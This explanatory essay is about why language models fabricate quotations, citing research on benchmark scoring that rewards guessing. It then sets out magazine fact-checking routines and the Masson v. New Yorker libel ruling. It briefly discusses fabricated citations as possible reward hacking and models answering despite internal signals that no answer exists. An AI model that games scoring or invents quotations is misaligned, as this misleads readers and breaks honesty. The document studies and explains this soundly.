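# What professional fact-checking teaches about stopping language models from inventing quotations

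## How a language model comes to invent a quotation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. Sometimes they attribute quotations to people who never said them. In a fictional example, a user asks a chatbot what Dana Whitlock, a county roads commissioner, said about the closure of the Mill Lane bridge. The chatbot replies that Whitlock said, "Public safety has to come first, and we will not reopen the bridge until every inspection is complete." The sentence is fluent and sounds like something a commissioner would say, but Whitlock never said it, and no article, recording or set of minutes contains it.

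Researchers call an invented quotation a hallucination, their word for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Quotations are unusually checkable because quotation marks mean that someone used those exact words.

### Kinds of false quotation

The Whitlock sentence is a fabricated quotation, one that the named person never said or wrote. Suppose instead that she did speak, and the minutes record her as saying "We closed it on Tuesday because inspectors found a crack in the north pier." If a model writes "We shut the bridge after inspectors found dangerous cracks," it produces an altered quotation, a real statement reworded but still in quotation marks. If it prints her exact words but credits them to the mayor, the result is a misattributed quotation.

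An accurate quotation can also mislead. If Whitlock said "The bridge is safe for people on foot, but nobody should drive a lorry over it", then quoting only "The bridge is safe" uses her exact words but reverses her warning to drivers. A checker, someone other than the writer who verifies a text before publication, therefore has to run two tests. The first is for a verbatim match, which means that the quoted words appear in the source, exactly or within stated tolerances. The cropped quotation passes that test but fails the second, which is for support, meaning that the quoted words establish the claim they are attached to.

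### How the sentence gets written

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding step then chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling methods pick at random from the more likely ones. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. An opening quotation mark is a token like any other. After it, the likely continuations resemble what officials are quoted as saying, and the model keeps adding tokens until a closing mark becomes likely.

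The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability that a model generates an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, and the exact passage comes out about 0.5% of the time. To reproduce a long passage reliably, a model has to give nearly every token a probability close to 100%. When the passage comes from its training data, that almost always means the model has memorized it.

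A language model stores whatever text it has memorized in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It memorizes some texts nearly whole and most texts hardly at all. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. Yet Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could produce a near-perfect copy of the book from the first few words of chapter one. A model is much less likely to have memorized a remark made at a county meeting.

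A language model generates a remembered sentence and a merely plausible one by the same process, and they differ only in how high a probability it assigns to their words. Even that difference is hard to interpret. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, had the open model OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages and checked whether its next ten tokens, about the length of a soundbite, matched the original exactly. Exact matches were roughly 24% as common for passages outside its training data as for passages in it. The researchers also searched for prompts that would make an older model, Llama 2 13B, print a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They found such prompts, and were equally successful with a statement the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model's training had ended. Getting a model to print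 a real quotation word for word therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the model had stored it.

A language model may recall a passage only partly and produce an altered quotation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B some text from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probabilities of various continuations. The most likely, at 14.8%, was slightly wrong, while Fitzgerald's own text came second, at 14.3%. Greedy decoding would have produced the wrong version every time. The errors in their *Gatsby* tests were mostly small ones of spelling, punctuation or syntax. They also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages sampled from OLMo 2 32B's training data, and only 1.42% had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being continued exactly. That test supplied the preceding 50 tokens of the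 true text, which is far more help than a user gives by asking what a commissioner said.

Quotation marks in a model's output don't guarantee that a quotation is accurate, because nothing in ordinary generation ties the quoted words to a stored record. In a carefully edited newspaper, they indicate that somebody followed a procedure for checking the words.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to act as an assistant. Little in its training to predict text would make it stop at an unfamiliar name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They gave it an unfinished sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, and it filled in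 pickleball. A sport nearly always comes next in text of that kind, and the model had no other information to use.

Post-training is the later training, on examples and rewards, that turns a base model into an assistant. It also teaches the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or quote when the evidence is missing. In its assistant role, the same model replied that it could find no record of Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of internal signals they label "can't answer". These signals are active by default in conversations, and a familiar name switches them off. When the researchers artificially turned on the signals that indicate a known name, the model assigned Batkin a sport, seemingly at random.

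The mechanism fails when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote. His name had partly switched off the refusal, so the model made a plausible guess instead. The researchers had to push the signals hard to get visible effects, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism. If the account holds for quotations, a model could be more likely to invent one for a prominent senator than for an obscure commissioner.

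Even when a subject is obscure, a model may still invent an answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten small open models and found internal signals that separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. Early components in the network strengthened the tendency to answer, and later components counteracted it too weakly. The researchers call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. How often the problem matters in practice depends heavily on the model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without web search, the share of accurate references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

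### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation of why post-training has not removed the habit. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a two-part argument. The first part concerns base models and holds even if the training data contain no errors. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and for an arbitrary fact no pattern helps with either. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a base model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, its error rate will be at least about the share of facts that appear there exactly once. If 20% of birthdays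 appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, mentions town meeting notes as a likely source of such one-off facts, and most statements by local officials also fall into this category. Repetition does not always prevent errors, however. Models still garble the titles of published papers that are mentioned many times, which the researchers attribute to neural networks storing information less reliably than databases.

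The second part of the explanation is scoring. Developers choose and tune models by their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model can raise its score by guessing rather than abstaining, like a student who fills in every blank on an exam.

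Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a 20% chance of being right, and a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." Guessing then earns 0.2 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would average 20 points and 80 wrong answers. It would still outscore a model that gave no wrong answers because it always said "I don't know."

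If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. In general, if a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess with a 20% chance | Confidence above which guessing pays |
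|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | 90% |

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions. They then added a safeguard: the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so the safeguard looks harmful on an ordinary leaderboard. With a 1-point penalty for errors, however, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust. But even when told of penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four leading models in the experiment scored below zero without the safeguard, lower than if they had never answered.

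Quotations fit the argument a little awkwardly. A grader who required a verbatim match would hardly ever reward an invented sentence, because it has almost no chance of matching a real one. But without a penalty the invention loses no points either, and a grader who marked on gist might well accept the Whitlock sentence, since officials do close bridges for safety. Showing that guessing is rewarded also does not show that the reward causes the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) reports experiments that found far more fabricated citations after post-training than before it, and notes that the theory does not separate the effect of incentives from lack of knowledge.

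### Where a check could go

People can intervene at three points on the path from training to reader. The first is training, chiefly post-training, where developers can reward a model for abstaining or copying accurately and penalize it for inventing quotations. This changes how often the model invents them, but it cannot guarantee that any particular quotation is real.

The second place is generation, where developers can restrict decoding so that after an opening quotation mark the model may choose only tokens that continue a passage in a real document. This requires retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval alone does not change how the model writes, since it still generates its answer token by token and nothing forces it to copy the source exactly. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model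 connected to a database may still corrupt the data while processing the search results. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three commercial tools up to 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok and put reporters' questions to them. Of 40 answers, 12 contained unsupported material, including several fabricated quotations. More often, the tools turned a person's attributed opinion into a plain statement of fact, which a search for false quotations would miss because the statement has no quotation marks. The sample was small and covered a single topic, so the rate is only a rough guide.

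The third is post-hoc checking, in which a program or a person looks for each quotation in a source after the model has written the text and before a reader relies on it. This is closest to what magazines do, and it depends on having the right source to search. The Whitlock sentence has no source, and a checker who finds nothing must decide whether the quotation is false or the search was too narrow.

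### Intent and the missing notebook

Magazines developed their routines to catch human error and fraud, and a model differs from a fraudulent writer in ways that affect which routines will transfer. A writer who makes up a quotation generally knows it, whereas a model may do so without intending to deceive anyone. According to Naboulsi, a charge of deception would require that a model represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and act on that difference, but the study does not test for this. The signals that Nguyen and colleagues found inside models come closer, since they did indicate that a question had no answer. But a stronger push towards answering overrode those signals, which is far from a plan to mislead.

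A checker can also ask a writer for backup material, meaning the recordings, transcripts, notes and documents that the writer hands over as proof. A model working from its weights has none. If a user asks where the Whitlock quotation came from, the model generates its answer the same way it generated the quotation, and may produce a newspaper and a date just as fluently. An engineer could log the probability of every token, but those probabilities measure how likely the wording was, not whether Whitlock said it. Researchers also cannot yet reliably work out how a model produced an answer by inspecting its internals. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn in training as "inscrutable" to their own developers, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the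 prompts they tried.

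## The New Yorker and OCCRP: how a quotation is checked before publication

A magazine writer who quotes somebody usually has a recording, a notebook or a document from the time the person spoke, which a chatbot lacks. At magazines with checking departments, a second person goes through that material before the article goes to press. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) calls this editorial fact-checking. In political fact-checking, groups such as PolitiFact judge public statements after someone has made them.

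The New Yorker, an American weekly, has the most famous fact-checking department. Fergus McIntosh, who now heads it, writes in *Trust is a fragile plant* (2025) that the magazine's founding editor set it up after a 1927 profile called the poet Edna St Vincent Millay's father a stevedore, when he was a schoolteacher. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of investigative journalists, has stricter written rules. A checker at The Atlantic, another American magazine, has described step by step how she checked one article.

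### One quotation, from notebook to proof

Suppose a New Yorker writer has interviewed Dana Whitlock, the fictional roads commissioner, and quotes her as saying, "We closed it on Tuesday because inspectors found a crack in the north pier." The checker first asks the writer how the article came together and where each part of it comes from. Canby, who was running the department when he gave the 2002 lecture *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, describes the job there as dismantling a piece and reassembling it.

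The writer also hands over backup material. The New Yorker used to accept only books, clippings and phone numbers, but since a libel suit over quotations in an article by Janet Malcolm, it has also asked for notes, tapes and transcripts. In *How fact-checking and reporting mix* (Williams, 2020), a discussion among four of the magazine's current and former checkers, Jonathan Blitzer recalled being given a writer's entire contact list, including unnamed sources, and the material behind a vivid scene, such as a YouTube clip or a photograph of a street.

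Freelance writers prepare much the same file. Cross's *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here's how to work with one* lists contact details for everyone interviewed, recordings, transcripts with the quoted passages highlighted, and copies of every document. If a character in one of her scenes wears a blue dress, she submits a photograph of the dress. According to a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), some reporters put each factual statement in its own spreadsheet row, with the file name and audio timecode beside it. For the Whitlock quotation, the file would need her phone number, the recording, the timecode of the sentence and, ideally, the inspectors' report.

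Once the checker has the file, they underline every fact on a printed proof. Alexandra Schwartz, another former checker in the discussion, said that most of the piece ends up underlined. In Literary Hub's *From Fact-Checking to Fiction*, a former New Yorker checker describes using a different colour for each source, so a sentence based on several sources gets several lines. The checker also has to confirm the facts inside quotations. Whitlock's sentence contains six: a closure, a day, an inspection, a crack, a location and the causal link expressed by "because".

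A checker therefore has to establish separately whether Whitlock said the sentence and whether it is true. If the bridge closed on a Wednesday, her words can match the recording and still give readers the wrong day. McIntosh writes that a falsehood may stay in an article when it reveals something about the speaker, provided the article rebuts it. A mistaken weekday reveals very little, so the simplest fix would be to paraphrase Whitlock and print the right day.

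The checker compares the printed words with the recording or transcript to find out whether she said them. When the source is a published work, the checker goes to the work itself. The novelist Susan Choi, a former New Yorker fact-checker, described sitting in a Times Square cinema at midday to confirm dialogue that the critic Anthony Lane had quoted from *Showgirls* (quoted in Longreads, 2025).

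Notes are weaker evidence than recordings. When the magazine began asking for notes, someone suggested requiring tape recorders, but it decided against that because it didn't want to dictate how writers worked. Some writers turned in typed pages and others illegible scrawl. Few people can write as fast as others talk, so a notebook holds key words and fragments. A writer who hears the best remark of the day after putting the pen away may write it down later in the car. Canby considers this legitimate reporting but concedes that the result isn't exactly what the person said. If a quotation matches such notes word for word, the writer copied the notebook correctly, but the notebook may not have Whitlock's words.

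Then the checker phones Whitlock. New Yorker checkers prefer to use both the notes and a call, since notes can be wrong. They ask her about the contents of the quotation instead of reading it to her: which day the bridge closed, who inspected it, what they found and where. They also ask how she knows. McIntosh considers this question particularly important, because a source is only as good as their access to the information. A commissioner who saw the crack is better evidence for it than one who was only told about it. Depending on the stakes, the checker may then look for corroboration, in this case the inspectors' report.

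Unless there is a good reason not to, the checkers also contact every other person and organization the article mentions, even those it doesn't quote. If the article blames a contractor for the state of the pier, they call the contractor. The call may expose an error or a missing side of the story, and under US law a thorough, good-faith effort to find the truth helps a magazine defend itself against a libel claim. Canby, who calls the process "a series of controlled explosions", also wants people to have their outburst before publication rather than afterwards.

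Sources often use the checker's call to retreat from something they said on the record. Schwartz said a checker's first responsibility is the accuracy of the piece and the second is backing up the writer. Early magazine checkers had more hostile instructions, which the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* quotes: "the writer is your natural enemy." If Whitlock denies having mentioned a crack but the recording shows that she did, the quotation can stand, though her denial might be a reason to listen again to what came before and after it.

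In newsrooms with a checker, the checker usually reports problems and suggests changes, and editors decide which to accept, according to GIJN. Literary Hub recounts that at The New Yorker, the checker, writer, editor and head copy editor met just before press time to go through the article page by page, and their questions could go well beyond wording. In the 1990s, long articles began to arrive less than a week before closing, and checkers took over the job of examining an article's logic and fairness, including its use of quotations, from overstretched editors. This is the test for support, and it requires someone to read the whole argument.

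### Whether to read a quotation back

The New Yorker's rule against reading people their quotations is older than its demand for notes. Canby says people dislike the way they sound and will claim they meant something else, even when they did say the words. The American Prospect defends the rule on similar grounds, arguing that people who ramble in an interview let slip things they hadn't intended to say, and that those remarks are often the most valuable. On this view, checking that the people exist matters more than checking their quotations with them.

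The objection is stronger when sources are powerful. A writer in American Journalism Review thought it "craven and deplorable" for reporters to routinely let political sources edit their own quotations in exchange for interviews. McGraw Hill's *Checking back* describes a San Jose Mercury News policy that let reporters decide whether to read material back and recommended reading technical passages to an expert. The policy did not allow reporters to read back or revise speeches and other public statements.

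Science writers have argued about this the longest, and many of their sources disagree with Canby. Undark's *Scientists and Journalists Square Off Over Covering Science and ‘Getting it Right’* describes a Twitter poll in which 79% of more than 4,600 respondents, most of them scientists, wanted a right to review articles before publication. Anyone could respond, so the poll is weak evidence of what scientists in general think. Those who want to review articles argue that one wrong word can change what a finding means. The writer Philip Ball agreed, and said he was happy to run quotations past sources if that got the science right. Another science writer, commenting on the article, recalled sharing part of a quotation with a source for clarification and being asked to insert an entire paragraph from a press release.

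Heidi Schultz, a checker at National Geographic, told Borel and colleagues that she would like to go back to emailing sources their quotations, which the magazine had stopped allowing. She said that when a checker paraphrases, the source may answer a slightly different question from the one that matters, and that some sources become defensive because they can tell the checker is withholding something.

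The industry has no rule on sharing quotations with sources before publication. Nineteen of the editors whom Borel and colleagues interviewed said they let nobody share unpublished material with sources during a check. Other outlets, including Ars Technica and Radiolab, shared quotations but changed them only to correct factual errors, for instance when a source had misspoken. Poynter (2020) reports that the E.W. Scripps Company often reads quotations back to sources, while the Denver Post forbids sending them content unless a senior editor approves. Borel and colleagues list the Washington Post among the outlets that share quotations, but editors there told Undark that reporters are not allowed to.

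How much evidence the New Yorker rule gives up depends on the backup material. If there is a clear recording, reading the sentence to Whitlock adds almost nothing to the evidence about her wording, and it gives her a chance to withdraw it. When the only backup is a notebook, she is the only witness besides the reporter, and a checker who asks her only about the facts doesn't find out whether she remembers the same words. Her answer would still be hard to weigh, since she may have forgotten her phrasing and has an interest in improving it.

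### "On author" and the hedge

Fact-checkers at The New Yorker sometimes can't confirm a statement even after making all their calls. If the magazine prints it on the writer's word alone, they call it "on author". The writer John McPhee described the term in an essay about the department. According to Commonweal's summary of McPhee, most of these statements couldn't be verified even in theory, but the magazine lets a few others through for some reason. If a claim could be verified in principle but the checker hasn't managed it, the magazine usually cuts it.

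Commonweal's example is a profile of the philosopher Derek Parfit in which the writer found "something not-there about him", an impression no document could prove or refute. Checkers do question such impressions. Jiayang Fan, who checked for The New Yorker before writing for it, once wrote that a sense of malaise had come over her during an interview, and her checker asked whether she had documentation.

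The other treatment is the hedge, a change of wording that shows readers how well the evidence supports a claim. McIntosh mentions adding "according to", printing conflicting accounts side by side, and adjusting a sentence's tone to leave room for doubt. He says readers can often trace a checker's work through an article by its hedges and denials. An on-author statement has no such sign, so readers can't distinguish it from a sentence that three documents support.

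Neither treatment works well for a doubtful quotation. "According to Whitlock, inspectors found a crack" makes her responsible for the claim, which is useful if nobody can find the report. But "Whitlock reportedly said", followed by a sentence in quotation marks, still presents those exact words as hers. Printing the quotation on author is no better, because a recording could have settled whether she said the words. The honest options are to paraphrase what the notes support or to leave the sentence out. If a writer reconstructs a remark in the car afterwards and prints it in quotation marks, the quotation is in practice close to being on author, even if the notebook page goes into the file.

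### OCCRP's standards of evidence

OCCRP mostly avoids that risk. In *Fact-Checking*, its guide for reporters, OCCRP says they should ideally record every interview and give checkers a transcript, with an English translation of at least the relevant parts if the interview was in another language. If recording is impossible, checkers can accept detailed notes that the reporter wrote immediately after the interview, but the story then usually can't use verbatim quotations. A reporter with only notes from the Whitlock interview could write, without quotation marks, that Whitlock blamed a crack in the north pier.

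The same guide requires proof of every sentence. After an editor finishes with the text, the reporter footnotes all of it, and each footnote must identify the evidence and give its exact location. In the guide's example, from a story about the businessman Vincenzo Trani, a bare YouTube link is a bad footnote because the checker would have to work out what the video is and then watch an hour of Russian television for a mention of Silvio Berlusconi. The good footnote explains that the video is an interview with Trani and gives the time at which to start watching, so the check takes 30 seconds. When no single document settles a claim, the reporter has to use the footnote to make the case from several independent ones.

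For the most important claims, OCCRP requires original documents such as company records, bank details or emails. What a source told the reporter can add to that evidence but can't replace it. Reports in other media don't count as original evidence either. If the New York Times has reported that a company was founded in 2018, the OCCRP reporter must find the company records or write "As reported by the New York Times" in the story.

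The rule has two exceptions. General background, such as the date of a president's inauguration, needs only a link to a reputable news site. OCCRP's earlier investigations also count as proof if they went through the full check, so an error that a checker missed in one story can be used as evidence in a later one.

Other newsrooms are more flexible. *Sourcing and Record Keeping*, a guide for checkers, also puts first-hand evidence ahead of other people's accounts, but it lets a checker rely on at least three second-hand sources when no first-hand one is available. If those sources are newspaper articles, each must come from a different journalist who did original reporting, because a single wire story can appear on dozens of websites and look like widespread confirmation. A quotation copied from site to site can also look independently confirmed.

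OCCRP also restricts who may change the text once checking begins. Reporters may answer questions and supply new proof, but they must not change a single word. The checker marks each proven statement as complete and leaves comments on the rest. A senior editor who did not work on the story then clears the check, deciding what to do about weak evidence and removing the footnotes. Anything still questionable goes to Drew Sullivan, an OCCRP co-founder. Any significant change after that has to go back to a checker. Without these rules, a reporter or editor could tidy a quotation after the checker had matched it to the tape, and nobody would check it again.

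### A changed attribution at The Atlantic

The Atlantic's account shows how conversations can supplement documents. Rolzhausen (2023), in *Word by Word, Line by Line*, explains how she checked part of "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's 2015 article about the ideology of the Islamic State. The author either footnotes the piece or talks her through it, and she then asks what worries him most. She underlines facts in red pencil and marks legally risky passages with circled stars. Before speaking to a sensitive source, she writes a script.

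Unlike The New Yorker, The Atlantic reviews quotations with the people who gave them, though Rolzhausen doesn't specify whether checkers read them out word for word. A source's objection does not stop publication. The checker must make sure the quotation is accurate, attributed to the right source and presented in fair context.

One of Wood's main sources was Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known at the time for guiding foreigners who wanted to join the Islamic State. Wood's draft attributed to Cerantonio's friends a view about the group's duty to declare a caliphate. When Rolzhausen asked him about it, Cerantonio said the person was not a friend, only someone he talked to in chat rooms. Wood immediately realized who he meant, and the article now attributes the view to a Western convert in the group's ranks whom Cerantonio had called "something of a leader". Checking the wording against a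 transcript might not have exposed this problem, because the doubt was about who had said it.

A second passage was harder to check. According to the draft, Islamic State leaders would put themselves outside Islam if they failed to establish a caliphate. Cerantonio had told Wood exactly that, but he softened his position when Rolzhausen asked him about it. On its own, this looks like the kind of retreat Canby warns about. But Rolzhausen also asked two others quoted in the article, a British preacher who supported the group and a Princeton scholar of its ideology, and both thought the wording was too strong. Their agreement gave her a reason to take Cerantonio's second answer seriously as a description of what the group's supporters believed, though it didn't show whether he had said the original words.

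### What checking costs, and what gets past it

Checking takes a lot of labour. The New Yorker had eight checkers before the early 1990s and now has 30 people in the department, almost all full-time. Canby and a colleague once spent two months on excerpts from Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War, *A Bright Shining Lie*. They had to go to Sheehan because he kept his sources in 25 industrial filing cabinets near Washington. They found nothing to correct. At The Atlantic, a check can take a few hours for a very short article and months for a complex one with legal risks.

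Borel and colleagues collected more ordinary figures. Discover Magazine allowed three to four hours to check a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature. Editors reported paying checkers an average of $27.76 an hour, while the checkers interviewed reported earning an average of $34.27. At those rates, a 25-hour check would cost roughly $700 to $860. Cross has since put the usual starting rate at $50 an hour, which would raise the cost to $1,250.

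Most outlets don't use dedicated fact-checkers. In the 2018 survey, 34% did, 15% gave the work to copy editors, and the rest left it to writers and editors. Many editors without checkers told Borel and colleagues that they used a "sniff test", looking into a claim only if it sounded wrong. This works poorly against invented quotations, which usually sound like something the person would say.

Even a full check can fail. News Literacy Matters' *How do journalists fact check without using the internet* (2020) describes an article that The Atlantic retracted that year. The writer had persuaded a source, called Sloane in the article, to say that she had a son. The checker followed the routine and asked Sloane whether she had a child, and she said yes. Her lawyer later told the magazine that there was no son, and this time the editors looked for independent corroboration. Rolling Stone, which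 also checks its articles, had to retract "A Rape on Campus", and lawsuits over the article cost it millions of dollars. At the German magazine Der Spiegel, a star reporter fabricated many stories despite a research department of several dozen people.

Checkers are most likely to miss a problem when they look only at the material the writer gives them. Katie Palmer, an editor at the technology magazine WIRED, made this point to Borel and colleagues about science stories, where a writer can find a study to support nearly any conclusion. A checker can confirm that the study exists and that the article describes it accurately without learning whether other research contradicts the study.

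Dickey, in *Rise and fall of fact checking*, argues that checking is partly a performance. It assures readers, writers and editors that someone is taking great care, even when the care is superficial, and an article can pass every check while its assumptions or conclusions are wrong. An anonymous editor in the 2018 survey more bluntly called it a way for magazines to avoid lawsuits. The criticism is hard to answer with numbers because neither Canby nor McIntosh gives an error rate for The New Yorker. Borel and colleagues cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers in which 97% of errors went uncorrected, so published corrections are a poor substitute for an error rate. Dickey's complaint has less force for quotations, because a checker can find out whether a recording contains a sentence, even if judging an article's conclusions may be beyond any checker.

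### The routines

The three organizations differ in detail, and none of them follows every item below in the same form.

1. The writer notes the source of every claim, with the page, timecode or passage where the checker will find it.
2. The writer hands over the backup material: recordings, transcripts, notes, documents and contact details.
3. Someone who did not write the article checks it and marks every fact, including facts inside quotation marks.
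4. The checker compares each quotation with the recording, transcript or original work for a verbatim match.
5. The checker finds out whether the facts inside the quotation are true, and how the speaker knows them.
6. The checker confirms who said the words, and reads enough of the context to judge whether they support the claim they accompany.
7. The checker contacts the speaker, either to go over the facts alone, as at The New Yorker, or to review the quotation as well.
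8. The checker contacts other people in the article and seeks evidence from outside the writer's file.
9. The checker traces claims to original records and does not treat repetition in other media as proof.
10. Where evidence is missing, the editor cuts the statement, hedges it or lets it stand on author. If only notes exist, a paraphrase replaces the quotation.
11. Nobody alters the text during checking except to fix what the check finds, and any significant later change goes back to a checker.
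12. An editor who did not work on the story rules on disputes and clears it for publication.
13. The outlet keeps the marked-up proof and the backup material, at least until the legal deadline for libel claims has passed.

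## Masson v. New Yorker: how far a quotation may be altered, and what courts say of chatbots

The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, whom Janet Malcolm had quoted at length in an article, brought the libel suit that led The New Yorker to ask writers for their notes. In 1991 the US Supreme Court decided in his case how much a writer may change a speaker's words before the quotation counts as false. The Court's standard is much more lenient than the rules magazines set for themselves.

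### Forty hours of tape

In 1980 the Sigmund Freud Archives hired Masson as projects director. Its board dismissed him soon after he gave a lecture on his own theories about Freud. Malcolm then interviewed him and recorded more than 40 hours of their conversations, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The New Yorker ran her article in two parts in December 1983, and Alfred A. Knopf published it as a book the next year. Much of the article consists of long quotations in which Masson describes himself, and he comes across badly.

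Masson sued for libel, a false written statement that damages someone's reputation. The tapes showed that he had said a number of the things he complained of in nearly the same words, and those passages dropped out of the case. Six passages remained, none of which matched the tapes word for word. Masson said that Malcolm had made up five of them and cut a crucial part out of the sixth.

In the first of the six passages, Masson says that Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, and Anna Freud, Freud's daughter and a leading analyst, enjoyed his company in private. He says he was "like an intellectual gigolo", someone they would not take out in public. Nobody on the tapes calls him a gigolo. Masson did tell Malcolm on tape that they thought him "a private asset but a public liability" because he was too junior to be seen with.

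Malcolm also seems to have joined remarks from different conversations. One passage describes a telephone call after her return to New York, in which Masson is elated because a publisher has taken his book. It ends with him saying, "Analysis stands or falls with me now." He did say those words, but in a taped interview. Malcolm told him it was a grandiose thing to say, and he replied that it had nothing to do with him, only with what he had discovered. Unless he said it twice, she moved the sentence into the phone call and left out the reply that softened it.

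Malcolm said that some conversations had gone unrecorded because she and Masson were walking or in a car, or because her recorder was broken. She said she had taken handwritten notes, typed them up later and thrown away the originals. Masson denied that she had ever taken notes. Several things counted against her. The disputed passages often resembled taped statements with a few phrases changed. She had the tapes and no tight deadline. She had also told the magazine's editor in chief that every quotation came from the tapes, and had sometimes given inconsistent accounts of when and where the unrecorded conversations took place.

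Before publication, a New Yorker checker, Nancy Franklin, telephoned Masson to confirm some of the facts. Masson said he was alarmed by the errors in the few passages she discussed and asked to see his quotations, but she promised only to get back to him. Franklin disputed his account. Either way, the tapes would have been a better check than the call, because they could have shown at once that the gigolo line was not on them.

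### The material-change rule

Masson was a public figure, so American law required him to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or acted with reckless disregard for whether it was. Spite is irrelevant, carelessness is not enough, and the proof must be clear and convincing.

Malcolm's case raised the question of whether deliberately changing a quotation is a knowing falsehood, since the writer knows that the speaker didn't use those exact words. Masson argued that it is, apart from corrections of grammar and syntax. The court of appeals had taken a nearly opposite view, protecting any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said.

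The Supreme Court rejected both positions. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that deliberately altering a speaker's words does not amount to knowing falsity unless it produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement." Libel law already overlooks minor inaccuracies if the substance of a charge is true, and Kennedy saw no reason to treat quotations differently. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences. Even with a tape, they have to add punctuation and make rambling speech readable, and they may correct an obvious slip such as a wrong name.

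But the Court would not let writers put their own interpretations inside quotation marks, because readers take those marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's statement rather than the writer's view of it. A remark's meaning also includes what it reveals about the speaker. The Court did not have to decide whether Masson was the greatest analyst since Freud, because a made-up boast can injure its supposed speaker whether or not its content is true.

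The justices then compared each passage with the tapes.

| Printed as Masson's words | Closest statement on the tapes | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Eissler and Anna Freud treated him "like an intellectual gigolo" | They thought him too junior to be seen with | Yes |
| Freud's house would have been "a place of sex, women, fun" | Its library was "priceless"; earlier, he talked of "great parties" there | Yes, though a closer question |
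| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was a return to his roots | No |
| Of his remark that psychoanalysis is sterile: "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because he believed it was true | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the greatest "who ever lived", after Freud | He alone held his position, against all other analysts | Yes |
| Eissler urged silence as the honorable course, but "he had the wrong man" | Eissler also said he would save face and might get his job back | Yes |

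The rule allows Malcolm's changes to the quotation about Masson's name. She replaced "just liked it" with "it sounded better" and dropped most of a long explanation, but readers still learned that Masson had taken back an abandoned family name. The rule does not allow the gigolo line, because there is nothing shameful about being junior, while "gigolo" suggests someone who trades intellectual integrity for gain.

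In the last passage, Masson did say the sentence about the wrong man and most of what comes before it, but Malcolm's cut changed what he was refusing. On tape he turns down an appeal to honor that came with an offer to save face and a hint of reinstatement, while in print he seems to call himself the wrong man to do the honorable thing.

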